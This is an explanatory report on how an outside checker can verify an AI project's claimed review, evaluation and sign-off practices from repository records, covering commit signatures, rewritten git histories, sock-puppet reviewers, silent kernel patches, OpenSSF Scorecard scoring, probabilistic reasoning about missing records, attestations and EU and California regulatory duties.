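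### What signatures and GitHub's own times add

Developers can sign a commit with a private key, and GitHub marks it "Verified" if the signature matches a key registered to their account. The signature covers the whole commit, including its dates, so it is good evidence that someone with the key approved that exact version. But it doesn't show that the dates are true, because people can sign a commit with a false date.

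The times GitHub itself records are more useful against backdating. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the site stores a record of when it verified a signature, and nobody can edit that record. If a commit is dated March but GitHub first verified it in September, the checker knows only that it existed by September. The feature became generally available in December 2024 (GitHub, *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available*, 2024). For older commits, GitHub creates the record the next time it checks the signature, so the recorded time can be years late.

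GitHub's "Verified" label does not always show that a commit's author signed it. GitHub keeps the label even after the owner revokes the key, so a commit signed with a stolen key can remain "Verified". GitHub also signs commits that people make through its website, and the label then shows that the commit came through GitHub, not that the author has a key. Genuine commits can also lose the label, because the site's "Rebase and merge" option replaces signed commits with unsigned copies.

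Developers rarely sign their own commits. Sharma and Kancherla examined 869,437 commits made from April 2020 to December 2024 in 60 popular projects and found that about a third had valid signatures. After they excluded bots and commits made through GitHub's website, 9.65% of the remaining 399,520 had valid signatures. The share was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects, which included PyTorch and Transformers. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence of tampering in a typical AI project, but it is a useful clue when the project's other commits of the same kind are signed, as in the Trivy case.

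GitHub also logs pushes, merges and force pushes, and links each one to the logged-in user who made it. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains how to filter this log for force pushes and compare the files before and after each one. Anyone who can read the repository can use the log. Before May 2023, outsiders had to ask GitHub's support staff for this information, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023).

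A checker can use this log to compare the author named in a commit with the account that pushed it. Sharma and Kancherla propose that GitHub make this comparison itself and leave a commit unattributed if the two don't match. A mismatch is often innocent, since maintainers regularly push other people's work.

GitHub sets the time of each approval, so a reviewer can't backdate one. If a project runs its own hosting server, its administrators control the database, so the times in it are less trustworthy.

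### Altered histories in 1.2 million repositories

Rapaport and colleagues measured how often published histories change. The August 2024 edition of the Software Heritage archive covered more than 310 million repositories and packages, and they studied the 111 million git repositories that the archive had visited at least twice. They compared each snapshot of a branch with the next. If a commit was in the earlier snapshot but missing from the later one, they counted the history as altered.

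The paper gives three very different totals, which are easy to confuse.

| What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Repositories with at least one missing commit | 1,218,547 (1.1% of those examined) |
| "Root cause" commits, which someone changed directly | 8,720,085 |
| Alterations across all branches | 12,542,848,352 |

The 8.7 million figure appears in the abstract as "rewritten histories", while the 12.5 billion figure appears in the introduction as "altered histories". The largest total probably includes every commit that got a new identifier because an earlier commit had changed, and it may count the same commit on several branches. The share of repositories with altered histories is the relevant figure for a checker who wants to know how unusual an altered project is.

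The researchers then sorted the root-cause commits by what had changed. The files or folders had changed in 76.8% of them. Another 13.3% had identical files but different metadata, such as the date or message. The remaining 9.9% were unchanged but now appeared only on another branch. Among the metadata-only cases, about 769,000 had a new author date and 667,000 had a new author. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method couldn't detect metadata changes when the files had also changed.

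Pull-request branches accounted for 37.57% of all alterations, which is normal because many contributors tidy their commits before a merge. Main branches came second with 11.39%, followed by the branches of Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates, with 9.56%. The main-branch figure, which the paper later calls a "12% alteration rate", is a share of alterations. The paper doesn't report what share of projects rewrote their main branch. In repositories with at least 100 stars, main branches accounted for only 1.8% of alterations and pull-request branches for 56%.

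Among GitHub repositories, 3.3% of those with at least 1,000 stars had an altered history, compared with 0.3% of those with no more than one star. Popular projects usually have more contributors and pull requests. If Software Heritage also visits them more often, it has more chances to detect a change.

#### Removed secrets and retroactive licence changes

Researchers found about 75,000 repositories where developers had removed files whose names suggested passwords, private keys or other secrets. The search could match any name containing "key", but a sample of the files included real credentials. The researchers also found 108 removed files with RSA private keys, in 23 repositories. Archives and earlier copies still contain a secret after developers remove it from the history, so they also have to replace the password or key.

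A search for altered licence files found them on the main branches of 32,169 repositories, including 76 with at least 1,000 stars. In most cases someone had moved, renamed or deleted the file. A licence-detection program could identify the licence before and after the change in 65,688 cases. Of these, about 79% were minor updates, such as a new version of the same licence, and 14% replaced the licence completely. After the project's history is rewritten, a new user sees the current licence as if it had always applied, and may be unable to find the older version, which granted different rights.

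A project could hide a broken promise by altering its safety policy in the same way. The checker should therefore compare the policy's history in the repository with any copies in Software Heritage or a web archive. The study didn't look for altered safety policies, and its methods can't distinguish honest changes from malicious ones.

#### GitHistorian

Rapaport and colleagues also released GitHistorian, a tool that looks up a repository in their data. It lists each altered commit recorded there, with its branch and the kind of change, and can show which files changed. Users can set it to run whenever they update their copy or switch branches.

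GitHistorian's results depend on when Software Heritage visited the repository. If a project rewrote its history and restored it between two visits, the tool won't detect the change, and several rewrites between visits will look like one. It also can't report changes more recent than the data the user has loaded. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a history is intact.

### Accounts under one person's control

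A sock puppet is an account that someone uses to pose as a different person. If a developer approved their own changes from a second account, the record would appear to show review by another person. The second account might have been created only a few days before its first approval, approve nobody else's work and never ask for a correction. Both accounts might also have used the same email address in their commits.

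The best-known use of sock puppets in open-source development is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. An attacker using the name "JiaT75" contributed useful work for about two years and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes puppet accounts that argued for the attacker's aims on mailing lists. Several GitHub accounts with little other activity also contributed changes related to the attack and then became inactive.

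The attacker behind the JiaT75 account didn't need fake approvals, because XZ Utils let the account merge changes without any. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) counted 24 pull requests that JiaT75 had merged alone, the first about ten months after the account's first commit. She tested whether such patterns would make the account stand out in data from XZ Utils and 19 similar projects.

One search looked for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review. Of the 1,996 people who had opened pull requests, it flagged four. The other search looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits but had been present for less than 20% of its history, and it also flagged four. Together the searches flagged six people, including the attacker. There were innocent explanations for the other five. One had taken over a project after meeting the previous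 maintainer in person, and another was a long-standing contributor whose earlier work was under a different email address.

Five false alarms are manageable if someone investigates each one. But Nealon designed the searches around an attacker she already knew about, so her results don't show how many unknown attackers the searches would find. She advises investigators not to presume malice, since people can have good reasons to use an alias.

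#### How accurate are the detectors?

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of fake activity on GitHub. The researchers' program looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days. In a test on a known malware campaign, it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts.

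The researchers couldn't measure the detector's precision because nobody knows for certain which stars are fake. Instead, they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts no longer existed on GitHub. About 90% of the repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This suggests that most of the flagged repositories were bad, but the researchers warn that even 99% precision would leave about 180 innocent ones among the 18,617 flagged. They also note that action against an account usually requires private evidence, such as IP addresses, which outsiders don't have.

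The method would be hard to apply to reviews because it detects groups of at least 50 accounts acting across at least ten repositories, and a fake reviewer might be a single account in one project.

*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers eight kinds of abuse, two of which directly concern anyone checking development records. In one, people credit a well-known developer as co-author of a commit, and GitHub doesn't notify the developer. In the other, people approve or comment on pull requests that are already closed, to make their profiles look more active. A checker can easily exclude these approvals from a review count because they come after the merge.

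The detectors scored above 89% on every measure, but they were tested on only 392 examples, about half of them abusive. Abuse is much rarer in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 accounts are abusive, it will flag 90 abusive accounts and 990 honest ones, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct.

Approvals generated in bulk also leave patterns in their timing. Dozens of approvals with identical text, posted seconds apart and months after the merges, can't have influenced those merges. Bulk approvals posted before the merges are harder to distinguish from a careless reviewer's hasty but real approvals.

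None of these studies or incident reports documents a faked safety review in an AI project. This is only weak evidence that such fakes are rare, because the researchers were looking for other things.

### Policies and test results added after the event

Developers can backdate a policy file as easily as a test result. If the file begins "In force since 1 March" but GitHub's log shows that someone first pushed it on 20 June, the public record supports only the June date. If a copy of the repository archived in April lacks the file, that would confirm that the file wasn't public then.

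Details inside a file can also show when it was written. If a test log dated March names a version of a software library that came out in May, someone produced or edited the log after March. A year's worth of logs that arrive in one push, in the same format and with evenly spaced dates, deserves a similar check. The team may simply have converted its old results to a new format, in which case it should still have the originals.

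### How much suspicion does an alteration justify?

An altered history may look damning, but honest projects alter theirs too. Consider 10,000 popular AI projects under three assumptions:

- 1% of them falsify their records;
- half of those that do so leave an alteration that the archive catches;
- 3.3% of honest projects also have an altered history, which is the overall rate that Rapaport and colleagues found for repositories with at least 1,000 stars.

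The first two figures are invented. Of the 100 dishonest projects, 50 would have an altered history, as would about 327 of the 9,900 honest ones. The probability that a project with an altered history is dishonest is then

50 / (50 + 327) ≈ 13%.

Finding an alteration would raise the probability that a project is dishonest from 1% to 13%, which is enough reason to ask the project about it but far too little for an accusation. If only one project in 1,000 were dishonest, the probability after finding an alteration would be about 1.5%. Finding no alteration would also prove little, because half of the dishonest projects would have none.

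The content of an alteration can be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than the fact that a record was altered. Suppose that 20% of the dishonest alterations removed a failed safety test from the main branch, but only 0.5% of the honest ones did. Among the projects that removed such a test, ten would be dishonest and one or two honest, so the probability of dishonesty would rise to about 86%. The checker should therefore recover and read the old version before drawing any conclusion.

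### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Most of the traces that a false record leaves can also come from ordinary work.

| Finding | Innocent explanation | Evidence that helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Commits vanished from a pull-request branch | The author tidied them before the merge | Whether reviewers approved the final version |
| Commits vanished from the main branch | Developers removed a password or a huge file | The old version, a notice from the time, and a new password |
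| A new commit has an old author date | The patch waited, or came from another repository | The committer date, the parent's date and the time of the push |
| An old commit has a new author | The person changed their name or email address | Whether all their commits changed in the same way |
| An account approves only one person's work | The two are colleagues in a small team | Comments that led to corrections, and activity in other projects |
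| Many approvals arrive within minutes | The reviewer had read the changes earlier | Earlier comments, and whether the changes were routine |
| A test result appears after the release | The team was late to publish a private result | A log or hash that an outsider received before the release |

The checker may be unable to settle some cases. Suppose nine of the 51 approvals in the invented project came from a week-old account that approved only one developer's changes. Without GitHub's private data, the checker probably couldn't prove that the developer controlled that account. But the checker could describe the account's activity and report the share of approved changes with the nine approvals (51/60, or 85%) and without them (42/60, or 70%).

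The checker may be able to decide whether the project kept its promise without relying on these approvals. If the four changes with no sign of a second person are confirmed as violations, the project broke its promise whoever owned the new account, and the checker can say so without accusing anyone of fraud.

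## Judging missing or sparse records and asking for more evidence

Even a genuine record can have gaps. In the invented project, four safety-relevant changes show no sign that a second person was involved, and release 2.4 has no evaluation log. These gaps don't prove that nobody did the work, but if the checker ignored them, any project could pass by keeping no records. How much a gap counts depends on how likely the work was to leave a trace and what else could explain the missing trace.

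### Why a trace may be missing

| Reason | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The team skipped the step | A developer merged their own change late on a Friday | Similar changes have traces, and nobody can explain this one |
| The team did it in private | Two developers discussed a vulnerability by email | An earlier statement that such work happens elsewhere, or a discussion published later |
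| The team did it but didn't record it | Two developers read the change together on a call | A correction that only a reader would have asked for |
| The record disappeared | The CI service deleted its old logs | A gap that starts or ends on the date of a deletion or a move to another site |
| The step was impossible | Only one person was working on the project | A single active contributor in that period |

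Reviewers can often learn more from the pattern of gaps than from any single gap. If every approval from before March is missing, the project may have moved to a new hosting site that month. If approvals are missing only from one developer's changes, that developer probably skipped the step.

As Scorecard's documentation notes, reviewing every change is infeasible for a project with one active participant, and small teams sometimes aim to review only a share of their changes, such as half. For *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) ran Scorecard on 146,951 projects from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. About 75% scored zero for code review. Projects with more contributors tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 means the two rankings match exactly).

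A one-person project that never promised review hasn't broken a commitment if it has no review records. But if its developer promised that a second person reviews every change, working alone doesn't excuse the missing records, because it confirms that no second person reviewed the changes.

### The kernel patches that nobody discussed in public

Linux kernel developers are supposed to discuss every patch on a public mailing list before it is merged. Their rules make an exception for serious vulnerabilities, which developers may discuss on a closed list so that attackers don't learn about them before users have the fix. *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) tested whether someone could identify these fixes by their lack of public discussion.

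The researchers reused the 2019 kernel email study's method of grouping similar patches and commits, this time to find commits that matched no email. An incomplete archive would have made ordinary patches look secret, and the official archive covered only about 100 of the project's roughly 200 lists, so they subscribed to all the lists. They collected 516,197 messages from May to December 2019 and compared the patches in them with 30,396 commits from the same period.

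About 96% of the commits matched an email, and 1,240 did not. Of these, 64 undid an earlier commit, and 48 came from Linus Torvalds, who owns the official repository and has the final say on what goes in. The researchers read the other 1,128 by hand and found 29 commits that fixed 12 vulnerabilities. They contacted 12 developers who had written these fixes, and all of them confirmed that the patches concerned security and had been discussed privately.

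Confidential security fixes therefore made up only 2.3% of the commits with no public discussion. The paper doesn't break down the remaining 1,099. Some would be matching errors, and some patches may have been sent before the researchers began collecting emails. But many authors had skipped the discussion. The researchers asked 18 of them, and the 14 who answered all confirmed that they had never posted the patches publicly, typically saying they had forgotten. One maintainer had added 40 such patches and hadn't expected so many. Most were minor style changes, but some were invasive changes that the maintainer agreed should have had public review.

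The paper also concludes that some companies deliberately bypass public review in the parts of the kernel they maintain. This is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from patches whose author and maintainer had email addresses at the same company, and the only maintainer whose answer they report had forgotten to include the public list.

A checker who counted all 1,240 commits as violations would have accused developers who followed the security exception exactly, but one who attributed every missing discussion to confidential security work would have excused the maintainer with 40 undiscussed patches. Because the commits all lacked recorded discussion, the researchers could tell them apart only by reading them and asking the developers who wrote them.

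Ramsauer and colleagues also showed that a list of silent commits is useful to attackers. Reading the unmatched commits would take about ten minutes a day, compared with more than three hours for every new kernel commit. For most of the vulnerabilities, an attacker would have had between 2 and 179 days before Debian or Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, shipped the fix. They recommend that developers hold a public review once a vulnerability is no longer secret. If a project does this, the missing trace appears late, and a checker should look for it before reporting a gap.

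### Why Scorecard separates "inconclusive" from zero

An automatic tool can't ask a project's authors for more evidence, so its developers have to decide in advance how to score a gap. Scorecard gives a result of −1 when it finds no conclusive evidence or when an internal error stops a check. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, explain that Scorecard uses −1 so that an inconclusive check doesn't lower the project's overall score, as a zero would.

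Suppose a project scores 4 for code review and 10 for its security policy, and has no automated workflows whose permissions Scorecard could inspect. The overall score is a weighted average in which high-risk checks, such as code review and workflow permissions, have a weight of 7.5, and medium-risk checks, such as security policy, have a weight of 5. If these were the only checks, the overall score would be 6.4 if the missing check were left out and 4.0 if it were counted as zero.

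| Treatment of the missing check | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | (4 × 7.5 + 10 × 5) / 12.5 | 6.4 |
| Count it as 0 | (4 × 7.5 + 10 × 5 + 0 × 7.5) / 20 | 4.0 |
| Count it as 10 | (4 × 7.5 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 7.5) / 20 | 7.8 |

Zahan and Williams report that earlier versions of Scorecard gave projects with nothing to inspect a full score of 10 on the checks for dangerous workflows, workflow permissions and pinned dependencies (fixed versions of other people's software). They examined 50 repositories for each check by hand and confirmed that the program now gives −1. The old rule mattered because more than 72% of the npm projects got −1 on each of these checks. A project's old and new scores may therefore differ even if its practices didn't change.

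Scorecard's check for signed releases returned −1 for 97.7% of the projects, probably because most of them publish releases through npm, while the check looks for them on GitHub.

People who use the results can lose the distinction again. In part of their analysis, Zahan and Williams treated −1 on the three checks as a sign that a project hadn't adopted the practice. That is reasonable for a project that could have pinned its dependencies and didn't, but less so for dangerous workflows, since a project with no workflows can't have dangerous ones. Scorecard prints the −1 as a question mark with a reason, such as "no releases found", and a checker should record both.

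### How much a missing trace should count

A little probability makes the reasoning about gaps explicit. Let p be the probability that the team did a step, as the checker judged it before looking, and let t be the probability that the step leaves a trace if the team does it. Assume for now that a skipped step never leaves one. If the checker finds no trace, the probability that the team did the step falls to

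p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Suppose teams evaluated 100 of 200 releases. If 90% of evaluations leave a log, 10 evaluated releases and all 100 unevaluated ones have no log. A release without a log then has a 10 in 110 chance of having been evaluated, or about 9%. If only 20% of evaluations leave a log, 80 evaluated releases lack one, and the chance is 80 in 180, or about 44%. That is close to the 50% chance for any release, so the checker learns very little from a missing log.

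| Share of completed steps that leave a trace | If the checker started at 50% | If the checker started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 20% | 44% | 88% |

A checker who already trusts a project can find no record where the work would very likely have left one, and still think there is about an even chance that the team did the work. Reasonable people may differ on the initial estimate of that chance, which is a judgement, so the checker should publish it with the result.

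The checker cannot estimate t from the posted logs alone. In the invented project, the checker knows about the three evaluations only because the team posted their logs. An evaluation without a log would be missing from the count, so the share with logs would come out at 100% however often the team forgot to post one. A fair estimate needs an independent list of evaluations, such as the bookings for the computing cluster. Without one, the best evidence is the team's own statement, made before the search, that it posts every log.

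Missing logs from many releases can be much stronger evidence of skipped evaluations than one missing log. Suppose a team evaluated either all of its 20 releases or none of them, both possibilities seemed equally likely at first, and each evaluation had a 20% chance of leaving a log. If the team had evaluated all 20, the chance of finding no logs would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so finding none would be strong evidence that it evaluated none. This holds only if the gaps are independent. If the team keeps all its logs on a private server, the 20 missing logs have one cause and are no stronger evidence than one missing log.

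If reviewers sometimes approve changes without reading them, we can't assume that skipped reviews leave no trace. Suppose approvals are recorded for 90% of the changes that were really reviewed and 30% of those that nobody read. If the initial probability of a real review is 50%, a missing approval would lower it to 12.5%, and an approval would raise it only to 75%.

### What a clean sample leaves open

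A checker who can't read every change may examine a random sample. If all 30 changes in it were reviewed, the overall rate of unreviewed changes could still be substantial. Let q be that rate. The chance that n randomly chosen changes include no unreviewed one is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

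For n = 30, q is about 9.5%, so a clean sample of 30 changes is consistent with a project that skips review for almost one change in ten. Lowering the limit to 5% takes a clean sample of 59 changes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A quick estimate of q is 3 divided by n.

The formula applies to a sample from a very large number of changes. If the checker read 30 of the invented project's 60 safety-relevant changes and found a review for each, as many as four of the other 30 could plausibly lack one. The project has four changes with no sign of a second person, and a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5.6% of the time. With only 60 changes, it is better to read them all.

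The sample also has to be random. The latest 30 commits, which Scorecard uses, may look unusually good because the project recently became more careful or expected an inspection. Even a random sample can't establish that a team reviewed every change, because an unreviewed change may fall outside it, but one confirmed exception is enough to refute a promise to review them all.

### Three verdicts and a chance to reply

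Each claim can get one of three verdicts. "Supported" means the expected traces exist for every case, appear genuine, and satisfy the strong reading of the promise. "Contradicted" means at least one case fails even the weak reading and the checker has looked into the other explanations. Every other claim is "not determinable", which isn't a mild form of "contradicted". For these claims, the checker should state what evidence would have settled the question.

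Before publishing, the checker should send the project each apparent violation with a link and a specific question, allow a fixed period for the answer, and include the answer with the result. OpenSSF's Scorecard has a limited version of this, in which maintainers can add notes that users can display beside the results. The checker should test a reply in the same way as the rest of the record, and give much more weight to a log that existed before the question than to an explanation written afterward.

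In the constructed example, the team replies as follows.

- One of the four changes with no sign of a second person fixed a vulnerability. The team opens the private discussion on GitHub, in which a second developer approved the fix the day before the merge. Nobody reviewed the other three, because the usual reviewer was on leave.
- The evaluation of release 2.3 on 25 August was the first. There was no earlier run.
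- Release 2.4 was evaluated on 14 November, four days before publication, but the upload failed. The team sends a log with a refusal rate of 96% and the hash of the released weights.

Before the search, the team had also said that the safety lead posts each sign-off in a public issue. The checker finds all four sign-offs there. Each names the version, was posted by the safety lead at the time, and has a GitHub timestamp from before publication.

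| Claim | Finding after the reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A second person reviewed every safety-relevant change before merging | Nobody reviewed three of the 60 | Contradicted |
| (b1) An evaluation ran before every release | The evaluation of 2.3 ran five days late | Contradicted |
| (b2) Every release met the pass mark | No known result is below 95%, but only the team vouches for 2.4 | Not determinable |
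| (c) The safety lead signed off every release | Four dated statements from the lead | Supported |

For (a), the reply raises the share with an approval from 85% to 87% and the share that counts on the lenient reading from 93% to 95%, but this doesn't change the verdict.

The late evaluation of 2.3 counts against (b1) only. Before searching, the checker had written down that a result below the pass mark would count against (b2), and changing that rule now would count the same failure twice. The log for 2.4 is probably genuine, but its date comes from the team's own cluster, and nobody outside the team saw the log before the release. The team could also have left out failed runs of any version.

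The records show that the project kept its promise about sign-offs, but this is less reassuring than it looks. The lead signed off 2.3 before anyone had evaluated it, so at least that sign-off can't have depended on a test result.

### Records to ask for next

A request for more evidence works best when it names the case and the record. For example, "Please send the cluster's job record for the evaluation of 2.4" could settle when that evaluation ran, while "Please show us your safety process" will usually produce a description of the process.

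For changes reviewed inside a company, the checker can ask for the internal review log, including the commit, the accounts of the author and reviewer, the time of approval and any comments. If the company won't release the comments, the other fields are enough to check whether a second account approved the change in time. A raw export is better than a summary, because a summary shows only what its writer chose to include.

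An audit trail is an automatic record of who did what in a system, and when. For the invented project, it might show who started the evaluation of 2.4, which file they loaded, and how many earlier runs had failed. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. A trail's trustworthiness depends on how separate it is from the people it covers, so a log that the testing team can edit is little better as evidence than a spreadsheet.

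When the records have to stay private, outside evaluators can help by publishing a statement. In it, they should identify the weights by hash, give the dates of their work, and describe what they ran and what they only read about. They should also disclose who paid them and whether the developer could veto publication.

### Attestations of review and testing

Projects could answer these requests more easily if they created the evidence as they worked, for example as attestations. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement that someone carried out a given step on a given item. Build provenance is one kind, and others can cover reviews and tests.

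in-toto is a framework for making and checking such statements about any part of how people produce software. As Zahan and colleagues describe it, the project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. The people responsible then sign a record as they complete each step, and a user can compare the records with the plan. This is close to the checker's own procedure, except that the project writes the expected traces down itself.

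Each in-toto statement identifies an item by its hash, gives the statement's type, and then provides the details. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* lists the types that in-toto's maintainers had vetted by June 2026. The list includes a type for test results but none for code review, so a project might have to define its own. An attestation for the invented project's evaluation could contain the hash of the weights, the version of the test, the pass mark, the refusal rate and the time of the run. The in-toto developers say the framework is still under development and that better tools for adopting it are to come.

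The SLSA framework's rules for source code cover reviews more directly. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

1. The project keeps its code in a version control system.
2. The hosting site preserves the history and issues a signed record of each change.
3. The site enforces the project's own rules on chosen branches and records that it did so.
4. Two trusted people have to agree to every change on protected branches.

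Level 4 closes several loopholes that a checker would otherwise have to look for by hand. The approval must cover the final version, so an author can't add code afterwards. Each approval applies only to a particular repository and branch. Both people must have the project's authorisation to approve changes, which rules out approval by an outsider but not by a second account that the project has authorised. Projects may exempt trusted bots.

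The site also has to create its records at the time of the change, so nobody can use this scheme to certify work retroactively. SLSA makes no claims about changes made before a project joined, and a checker who asks for attestations of the invented project's 60 changes will get none if the project joined after making them. If a project switches a rule off, its claim to have followed that rule continuously starts again from the next change made with the rule on.

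SLSA also has practical gaps. It leaves the format of the detailed records to each hosting site, so a tool that reads one site's attestations may not be able to read another's. It mentions records of code reviews and test results only as examples. The permitted values for the summary that users receive stop at Level 3, apparently by oversight, though a project can add its own labels.

Attestations of review make approvals harder to forge or backdate, but they are no better as evidence of careful reading.

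### What regulators can demand

Outsiders can see a project's private records only if the project agrees to share them, but regulators can sometimes require access. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document how they trained and tested a model, including the evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

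Many open-weight developers are exempt from that duty. The exemption covers models that have a free and open-source licence and public weights, architecture and usage information. Their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither would help someone check a safety evaluation.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can request documents and further information, and can evaluate a model itself if these are insufficient. Under the Act's original text, the Commission can fine these developers from 2 August 2026.

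California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It imposes the most duties on developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

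SB 53 has no separate exemption for open-weight models, but its thresholds leave out nearly all open projects. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't entitle outsiders to see internal records. Developers may redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

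A common estimate of training compute shows how few projects these thresholds reach. For an ordinary model, it is about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens would need

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about 12% of the European threshold and 1% of the Californian one. If the invented project's model were this size, neither law would give a regulator its evaluation logs through these provisions. Lawmakers can change both thresholds and exemptions, so anyone who wants to rely on them should read the current text.

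### What the requests cost

Exporting a review log may take a company employee an afternoon, but the same request could use up the time that someone maintaining a project alone in the evenings has for that week's security fixes. There is some indirect evidence that formal practices are a greater burden on small projects. Zahan and Williams found that higher Scorecard scores were associated with slower replacement of vulnerable dependencies among older projects and those with fewer contributors and users. They suggest that the extra work may be the reason, but they didn't measure workload.

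A checker can reduce the burden by asking only for records that could change a verdict. In the invented project, that meant asking about four changes and two releases. After the team confirmed that nobody had reviewed three of the changes, asking about the five that a second person had merged could make the percentage more precise but couldn't change the verdict on claim (a).

Review logs contain people's names and often blunt opinions of their colleagues' work. The checker usually needs to know only that the author and reviewer were different people, so the project can replace each name with a consistent label. An independent person could check a few labels against the original accounts. Projects may also have to delete records for legal or privacy reasons. SLSA allows this if the project has a documented process, and recommends that both an administrator and a second trusted person approve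 each deletion. The log of deletions can stay private, so the checker may have to ask whether one exists.

Some evaluation logs contain dangerous requests and the answers that got past the model's safeguards, so publishing them would help people who want to misuse the model. The project could instead publish the scores, the number of runs and a hash of the full log, and show the log to an outside evaluator, who can check that it matches the hash.

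Publishing the checker's findings can also do harm, because a list of changes with no visible review may point attackers to vulnerabilities that users haven't patched yet, as the kernel study demonstrated. The checker should therefore share the list privately with the project first, and withhold any entry that the developers can show is a recent security fix until users have had time to install it.
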